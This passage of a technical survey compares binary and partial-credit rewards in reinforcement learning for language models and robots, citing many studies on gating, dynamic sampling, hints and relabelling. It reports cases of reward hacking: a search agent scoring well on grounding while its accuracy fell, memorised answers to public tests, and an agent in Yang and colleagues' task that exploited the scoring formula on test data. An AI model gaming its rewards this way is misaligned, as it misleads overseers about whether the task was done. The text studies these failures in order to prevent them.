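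In the row for 0.1, the model ended up worse on both measures than before training, even though a genuine repair that compiled should still have earned by far the most. *CCrepairBench* doesn't explain this result, which suggests that the training could be unstable. The judge is also imperfect. On 100 repairs graded by five experts, its agreement with the experts' most common verdict was 0.602, where 1 would be perfect. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.592.

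Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a project that reached a plateau, then ran into reward hacking, and then adopted a gate. The book is one author's account of small-scale work on one or a few graphics processors. The agent, a model with four billion parameters, answered questions by searching an index of Wikipedia. With a reward only for correct answers, its performance levelled off at about step 2,000, below that of Search-R1, a published agent with three billion parameters. Verma then rewarded F1, which here measures the overlap in words between the answer and the reference. Together with changes to the training method, this helped a little, but the agent still often answered from memory instead of searching. Allowing it four turns per question raised its accuracy on questions that need several searches by about 15 points, so the reward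 was not the only obstacle.

Verma next added four terms to F1. One rewarded grounding, the extent to which the retrieved passages supported the answer. The others penalised the number of searches, repeated queries and malformed search commands. The agent could improve on all four without answering correctly. At step 500 it matched the reference answer on 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000 its training score had risen to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. It searched about once per question, and its grounding score was about 88%. An agent that copied a phrase from the first passage it retrieved would produce similar figures, whether or not the phrase answered the question.

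At about step 1,300 the run collapsed into very long outputs. Verma doubled the length limit, but it collapsed again.

The remedy was to multiply the four extra terms by a gate:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − penalties)

The function σ rises smoothly from 0.5 at zero to 0.73 at one. An answer with no correct words gets no reward, even if it is well grounded. The extra terms count for 31% of their value at an F1 of 0.5 and 73% at an F1 of 1. The gate removes both bonuses and penalties from wrong answers, so a small penalty for searching can't determine the update in a group where every F1 is zero.

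A smooth gate gives partly correct answers some credit, which makes ties rarer, but it loses the strict gate's guarantee that a correct answer ranks first. An answer with an F1 of 0.7 earns 1.17 if its extra terms add up to 1, while a fully correct answer earns 1 if its extra terms add up to 0. Verma argues that the smooth gate is better because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this is not a real advantage because policy-gradient methods don't differentiate the reward.

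The book states that the gate ended the reward hacking, but its own comparisons suggest the gate played a smaller role. When Verma removed only the gate from the final design, the run did worse but did not collapse, whereas a run on F1 alone collapsed into repeated, pointless searching. The final accuracy is also unclear. Two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. The case illustrates how an agent can exploit a sum of rewards, but it doesn't show how much a gate improves performance.

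Verma also warns against using a gate when F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt. The gate then stays shut, so the extra terms have no effect and the attempts within most groups tie, as they would under a binary reward.

### Refusing partial credit

Some developers accept those ties and give no partial credit. Agentica and Together AI took this approach in 2025 with DeepCoder-14B-Preview, an open programming model trained on 24,000 problems. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, a program earned 1 if it passed every sampled test and 0 if it failed any or broke the format rules. For problems with many tests, the system used the 15 with the most complex inputs.

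DeepCoder's developers wanted to avoid reward hacking. VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model* gives two examples, printing memorised answers to public tests and handling simple edge cases without solving the core problem. A program that memorised the answers to three of 15 tests would score 0.2 under a pass-rate reward but zero under DeepCoder's.

DeepCoder, trained with a binary reward, reached 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini. This shows that a binary reward was enough for strong results, but not that partial credit would have done harm. In Li and colleagues' controlled comparison, models trained on pass rates finished only slightly behind those trained on a binary reward and did not collapse into memorised answers.

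A binary reward is also only as strict as its tests. If a program fails 10 of a problem's 100 tests, a random sample of 15 tests will miss the fault 18% of the time. Choosing the hardest tests instead should lower that figure if the program fails on hard inputs.

Agents can also take shortcuts when only the final result is rewarded. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to pick out the phrase that conveys a tweet's sentiment. With only the test score as its reward, it wrote the scoring formula into its program and searched the test tweets for the best-scoring phrase, without training a model. The researchers attribute this partly to the lack of partial credit, because loading the training data was difficult and earned no reward by itself.

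### Starting graded and ending binary

A schedule uses partial credit early in training, when full successes are rare, and removes it later. Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, gives a simple formula:

reward = w × (binary reward) + (1 − w) × (graded reward)

In a run of 200 steps, w is 0 until step 50, rises evenly to 1 by step 150 and stays there. Sahoo also tried the reverse order, from binary to graded. The binary reward included a small bonus for correct formatting. The graded reward combined the numerical closeness of the answer with measures of fluency, consistency and apparent reasoning, the last judged by signs such as length and mathematical symbols.

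The paper's results don't support the claim in its abstract that the hybrids converged faster and trained more stably than either reward alone. On 100 school-level maths problems, the model trained on the binary reward got 40% right, the two trained on hybrids got 33% each, and the one trained on the graded reward got 28%. The graded-to-binary schedule had the lowest stability score of the four. Both hybrids and the purely graded run first reached their best training accuracy at step 4, long before the hybrids began to mix the rewards.

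The experiment is too small to rank the methods because it ran each one only once, using four answers to a single problem at a time. The graded reward was also a poor measure of progress, since an answer of 99 instead of 100 to a word problem may come from a completely wrong approach.

The change has to come while the model still sometimes solves the task, as the safe and risky programs show. As L falls from 1 to 0, the risky program becomes the better choice at 0.39. If the model has stopped writing risky programs by then, all its attempts fail, and every group ties under the binary reward. The reverse schedule has a different weakness. It ends with the graded reward, under which a model can keep earning partial credit without solving the task.

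The strongest evidence for a schedule comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers built DELTA, a benchmark of artificial programming problems, to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model something it could not do at all. One family of problems, HAS, comes from a game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. A program might have to accept every robot whose tape contains the sequence green, green, red, blue, blue. The researchers invented the programming language for these problems, so the model can't have seen it before. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test problems in 128 tries at each.

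They trained the model on 742 such problems, with 48 problems and 16 attempts at each per step:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Binary only | No progress |
| Pass rate only | Pass rate levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Pass rate, then binary | Under 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

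The number of attempts per step helps explain the result. The model generated 768 programs in each step. At a success rate of 0.01%, it would write a correct one about once in 13 steps. At 0.5%, it would write about four in every step, which is enough for a binary reward to reinforce. The warm-up on pass rates only had to make full solutions common enough for training to continue with the binary reward.

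This may also explain why Li and colleagues' two-stage run only matched ordinary binary training. Their DeepSeek model reached about 40% on test problems with a binary reward alone, so many of its groups already contained both successes and failures. Sun and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. Their untrained model solved a few of the easiest problems involving programs that simulate bouncing balls. A binary reward without a warm-up then raised the success rate on these programs to about 70%, again with a sudden jump. They report that a warm-up still made training faster and smoother when the initial success rate was low but not zero.

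The mixture of problems probably matters too. Every HAS problem requires a program that recognises a sequence of colours, so a method that solves one helps with the rest. Li and colleagues' problems were more varied, and each came up in training only about 14 times on average. A lucky success on one hard problem would have helped much less with the others, and partial credit would have had to lead the model to a different solution each time.

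A warm-up can also fail on a single family of problems. On PREPEND, a harder family from the same game, training on pass rates raised the pass rate slightly before progress levelled off, and the model never wrote a program that passed every test. Switching to a binary reward at that point would have given every program in a group the same reward.

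## Learning from a binary reward by other means

A binary reward jumps from 0 to 1, but its average changes smoothly. For any one task, the average binary reward is p, the policy's probability of success, and p moves by small amounts as training adjusts the network's parameters. A policy that succeeds 31% of the time has a higher average reward than one that succeeds 30% of the time, although every attempt by either policy scores 0 or 1. The policy-gradient rule follows the slope of this average, which for a binary reward works out as:

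∇p = p(1 − p) × (average of ∇ log π over successes − average of ∇ log π over failures)

An update in this direction makes whatever distinguishes successes from failures more common. If the baseline is the group mean, the learner can estimate that difference only from groups that contain both successes and failures. The main difficulty with a binary reward is therefore sampling both outcomes. Larger groups are more likely to include both, and computing advantages against a fixed reference lets groups with identical rewards contribute. A developer can also change which tasks the policy attempts, what information it receives or where it starts.

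This effort can be worthwhile because a binary check on the real goal is less likely than a measure of progress to reward the wrong behaviour. In the example with three behaviours, over many attempts a binary reward favours finishing the first stage only if doing so sometimes leads to a solution, whereas awarding half a point for the first stage rewards finishing it regardless.

A binary check can mislead if an attempt can pass it by luck. OpenAI advises users to make tasks guess-proof, for example by replacing multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. If a model guesses among four options, a group of its attempts will usually include both passes and failures, but only chance determines which attempts pass.

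### Drawing more questions until the outcomes differ

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced dynamic sampling. The system samples a group of answers to each question, discards the groups that are all right or all wrong, and draws more questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. Without this step, the number of useful groups falls during training as the model masters more questions, and the updates become smaller and noisier.

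The number of extra answers the model must generate depends on how often groups tie. A batch in *DAPO* contains 512 questions with 16 answers each, or 8,192 answers. If half of all groups tie, filling the batch takes about 16,384 answers. At the 69% tie rate in Nie and colleagues' run, it would take more than three times as many answers as the batch holds. Yu and colleagues report that total training time hardly changed, because the longest answers determine how long each round of sampling takes and the model needed fewer steps. The extra answers would matter more to a developer who pays for every token or whose system doesn't wait for the longest answers.

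They trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths problems and added their techniques one at a time. The scores are for AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, averaged over 32 tries at each question:

| Training method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + more room to raise the probability of unlikely tokens | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong answers | 41% |
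| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, but it was added after the other techniques, and the order may matter. The gain of eight points on a test of 30 questions is also only about two and a half questions. The comparison doesn't hold the number of sampled answers fixed, so using the same amount of computation for larger batches or groups might have achieved some of the improvement. Nie and colleagues note that there is still no direct comparison between dynamic sampling and a fixed reference.

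*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a less favourable result for dynamic sampling. With groups of eight, it raised the quantity that the algorithm maximises but not the model's accuracy, and each step took considerably more compute. According to the paper, this is because the method can remove every correct answer to a question and leave only the wrong ones. The method in *DAPO* keeps or discards all the answers to a question together, so it can't do this, and the experiment may have tested a different procedure.

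### Choosing tasks of middling difficulty

A developer can also avoid ties by estimating the policy's success rate on each task and training on the tasks it solves some of the time. The factor p(1 − p) in the slope is largest at a success rate of 50%, where ties are also rarest.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes dynamic sampling for inherently favoring middling questions, which could keep a model from improving at the edge of its abilities. But ordinary GRPO favors them too, because tied groups provide no learning signal. Dynamic sampling replaces tied groups with groups for randomly drawn questions, which adds useful groups without changing the balance between hard and middling questions among them.

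*Reinforce-Ada* varies the number of attempts per question, so that hard questions can get enough to include a success. At a success rate of 1%, a success still takes 100 attempts on average, whether they come in one large group or many small ones. Adaptive sampling moves computing time to hard questions, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the model learns from solving them. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead keeps dynamic sampling and gives rare correct answers to hard questions a larger advantage.

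Selecting tasks based on the results of a few attempts can exclude some that the policy could learn. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) calculates that if a task has a 5% success rate, all eight of eight attempts fail 66.3% of the time. All attempts fail 44.0% of the time with 16 attempts and 19.4% with 32, but 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Success rates also change during training, so a task that a developer excludes as too hard at the start may be useful a few hundred steps later.

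### Worked solutions and hints

Supervised training on worked solutions can raise the success rate before reinforcement learning begins, even if the policy has never succeeded. A short phase of this training was enough in Razin and colleagues' experiments. The method requires solutions in a form the model can imitate, and these may not exist for the hardest tasks.

Another method uses a worked solution more sparingly, as a source of hints. When every answer to a question is wrong, the system adds a hint to the question and samples again. If some of the new answers are right, GRPO can learn from the differences in reward. But the model will not have hints after training, so it may learn little from answers that depend on them.

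Xia and colleagues trained a second model to write hints that avoid this problem. The second model takes the question, one of the failed answers and a reference solution as input, and generates four hints. The system rejects any hint that gives away the answer or a key calculation. The model in training then answers the question eight times with each remaining hint. A hint scores well if it leads to a mixture of right and wrong answers and the right answers don't depend on it too heavily.

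To measure this dependence, the researchers take each right answer and compare its log-probability with and without the hint. The average difference, ρ, is the hint reliance. They prove that

p ≥ p_hint × exp(−ρ)

where p is the success rate without the hint and p_hint the success rate with it. If half of the hinted answers are right and ρ is 2, the model must already solve the original question at least 6.8% of the time. If ρ is 10, the guarantee falls to about 0.002%.

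The inequality describes the model before the update, so it doesn't prove that training on hinted answers will help. It also implies that reliance can't be low when the model almost never solves the question without the hint. If the success rate is one in a million without the hint and one half with it, ρ must be at least 13. In practice, the system divides each difference by the length of the answer. This makes long and short answers comparable, but the guarantee no longer holds.

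Xia and colleagues trained two models for 500 steps on 15,000 maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, always without hints:

| Training | Llama, 3 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 37.8% |
| GRPO | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Hints from an external teacher (Scaf-GRPO) | 21.5% | 41.0% |
| The model's own hints (SAGE) | 23.9% | 42.3% |
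| Trained hint writer, ignoring reliance | 23.7% | 42.7% |
| Trained hint writer, penalising reliance | 24.6% | 44.2% |

The gain therefore survives without the hints, at 2.7 points for the Llama model and 3.1 for the Qwen model. It also carries over to two benchmarks outside maths, where the averages rose by 2.2 and 3.6 points. Merely creating mixed groups is not enough, since Scaf-GRPO ended up slightly below GRPO on maths. (The paper's text credits it with an improvement.)

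Penalising reliance changed the hints. One problem was to find the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. With the penalty, the hint writer gave an 18-word hint to express the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. One of the eight answers was then right. Without the penalty, the hint took 108 words and set up the coordinates and equations. Three of the eight answers were then right, but the model had less to work out.

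The method took 3.8 times as long per step as GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model. GRPO trained for the same number of steps, so it used less total time, and larger groups might have narrowed the gap in scores. The scores for GRPO, Scaf-GRPO and SAGE come from an earlier paper, and Xia and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best accuracy, which tends to make a method look better than it is.

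### Treating the result reached as the goal

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to produce successes in robot training without hints or extra attempts. The policy receives a goal as part of its input, such as the place on a table where a box should end up. If the robot pushes the box to the wrong place, the attempt fails for the original goal but succeeds for the place the box reached. The system stores the attempt under both goals, recalculates the rewards and trains on both versions.

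The learner must be able to use actions it chose while pursuing another goal. Q-learning methods such as DDPG can do this because they learn from stored past steps. GRPO in its usual form learns from new attempts at the current task.

In a simple test, an agent had to turn one string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time, and lost a point at every step until the strings matched. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that explores at random will practically never reach the target. An ordinary Q-learning agent solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, and up to 50 bits with relabelling.

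The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a target out of reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The reward was again binary at each step, −1 until the object was close enough to the target and 0 after that. DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, DDPG solved all three almost perfectly. The policy for picking up boxes succeeded in two of five trials on a real robot, and in all five after the researchers retrained it with noise in the box's measured position.

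Andrychowicz and colleagues also replaced the binary reward with several graded ones based on the distance between object and target. Neither DDPG nor DDPG with relabelling solved any of the three tasks with any of these rewards. They suggest two reasons. The graded reward differs greatly from the condition for success, which is only whether the object ends up close enough to the target. It also penalises moving the box the wrong way, and in some runs the robot learned not to touch the box at all, much as a mountain-car agent can learn to stand still in the valley.

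The result shows that simple distance rewards can fail, but it is not evidence against graded rewards in general. The researchers replaced the success reward with the distance reward instead of adding the two, so they did not test potential-based shaping as Ng, Harada and Russell proposed it. They also acknowledge that successful robot projects had used more complicated graded rewards, and that the bit-flipping task can be solved with a distance reward.

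Relabelling did not solve the problem of rare rewards. Two years later, *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) still called learning from them a major challenge. One limitation of relabelling is that attempts must produce varied results. If the robot never touches the box, relabelling can only substitute the box's starting position as the goal. For the picking task, Andrychowicz and colleagues started half of the attempts with the box already in the gripper, although they later found that placing some targets on the table also worked.

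The method also needs a way to find a goal that a given result satisfies. For a box on a table, that goal is the box's position. For a wrong answer to a maths problem, the goal would have to be another problem that the same reasoning and answer solve, and such a problem usually isn't available.

### Outcomes, steps and the amount of data

Another argument for rewarding progress is that feedback on each step reduces the data a learner needs. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) seemed to confirm this for maths. Reward models trained on judgements of each step were better at choosing the best of 500 solutions than those trained only on outcomes, whatever the amount of training data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that such gaps probably come from the algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the outcomes.

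They consider a learner with a fixed set of recorded attempts that can't make new ones. Each record shows every situation and action but only the total reward. The learner looks for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step rewards and applies any method designed for step-by-step feedback. Up to a constant factor, the error in its estimate of a policy's average reward is at most

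H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded attempts, |R| the number of candidate reward functions and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation to how often the recorded policy did.

C concerns single actions rather than whole attempts. Suppose a task has 20 choices with two options each, the recorded policy chose at random, and the total reward is the share of correct choices. A perfect policy makes each correct choice twice as often as the recorded one, so C is 2. Only about one in a million recorded attempts is correct throughout, but the learner doesn't need to see one, because it can work out what each choice is worth from imperfect attempts with different totals.

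This doesn't make an all-or-nothing reward equally informative. The theorem requires the total to be a sum of step rewards, so if the reward is 1 only when all 20 choices are correct, the description of the situation has to include whether the agent has already made a mistake. The recorded policy gets all 20 choices right about once in a million attempts, so C rises from 2 to about a million. The theorem compares rewards at the end with rewards at every step, not binary rewards with graded ones.

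Coverage is a particular problem for language models. The situation at each token includes all the text so far, so covering single actions is essentially the same as covering whole answers, as Jia and colleagues note.

The equivalence also holds only up to factors that grow as a power of the number of steps, and these can be large in practice. The thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses a verifier that must learn which step of a chain went wrong. By its formula, a verifier trained with feedback on outcomes needs 6.7 times as many examples as one trained with feedback on steps when the chain has 20 steps, and 21.7 times as many when it has 100.

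The argument from recorded data leaves open how an agent would find informative attempts on its own. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and got more mixed results. Their algorithm explores efficiently with feedback on outcomes alone, provided that a single set of data could cover the behaviour of all the policies under consideration. But they also constructed a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward, and only quadratically if the agent gets feedback on each step.

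Chen and colleagues also describe their algorithm as computationally inefficient, because in each round it has to search for the most optimistic combination of rewards and future values that still fits the data. The search is simpler if each action has only one possible result. Fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards would be easier, but they show that this can leave the agent never collecting the data it needs. These results establish what an ideal learner could learn from outcomes, and GRPO is a much simpler method.

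### When the policy never succeeds

OpenAI describes the limit of binary rewards in its fine-tuning guide. If a model has a 0% success rate at a task, reinforcement fine-tuning can't raise it. Verma, whose search agent appeared in the previous section, hit this limit in a first serious attempt at reinforcement learning. The task was far too hard for the model, so every attempt in every group failed, and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

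The true success rate may be slightly above zero even when the observed rate is 0%, so the lowest rate that is practical for training depends on the computing budget. With the 8,192 answers per step in *DAPO*, a success rate of one in a million would produce about one success every 122 steps, which is too few for useful training.

Even when training with a binary reward works, it may mostly make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. In one of Nie and colleagues' tests, training with a fixed reference raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but raised the chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points.

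Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, used an artificial search problem to test ways around the limit. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network and must give the path from the centre to a particular endpoint. In the hard version, which has ten branches of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced a correct path. The researchers deliberately ruled out supervised training, the obvious remedy, to study the alternatives.

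Dr. GRPO failed, as expected. So did three methods that might have helped: one that estimates the value of each reasoning step by sampling continuations, the progress rewards from *Rewarding Progress*, and one that rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right. All four solved an easy version with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time.

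The first two of these extra methods measure progress as a change in the chance of success, which stayed at zero before and after every step. To test the progress rewards more fairly, Prakash and Buvanesh used stronger provers that could solve the hard version about 65% and 85% of the time. Now 50% to 60% of the steps earned a non-zero progress reward, but the model still failed and often filled its answers with repeated characters, so a lack of reward differences was not the only obstacle. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training.

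Adding an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five nodes, worked without any change to Dr. GRPO or the binary reward. A model trained on this mixture reached about 85% on the hard version. Training on the easier problems alone gave about 65%, so they evidently taught a search method that also worked on larger networks. Once the model sometimes solved the hard problems, the binary reward could reinforce those successes.

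This qualifies OpenAI's rule without contradicting it. A model can't learn a task from successes it never has, but it can learn the necessary skill from a related task. Sun and colleagues got past the same limit with a warm-up on pass rates instead. The star-network evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task, and the researchers had to write their own versions of several failed methods because no official code was available.

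The easier problems also have to require the same skill as the hard ones. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in networks with only two branches, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which doesn't work when there are ten. With five branches of only two nodes each, it learned to look up the answer in the list of connections instead of backtracking. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved only the easy half of the problems.
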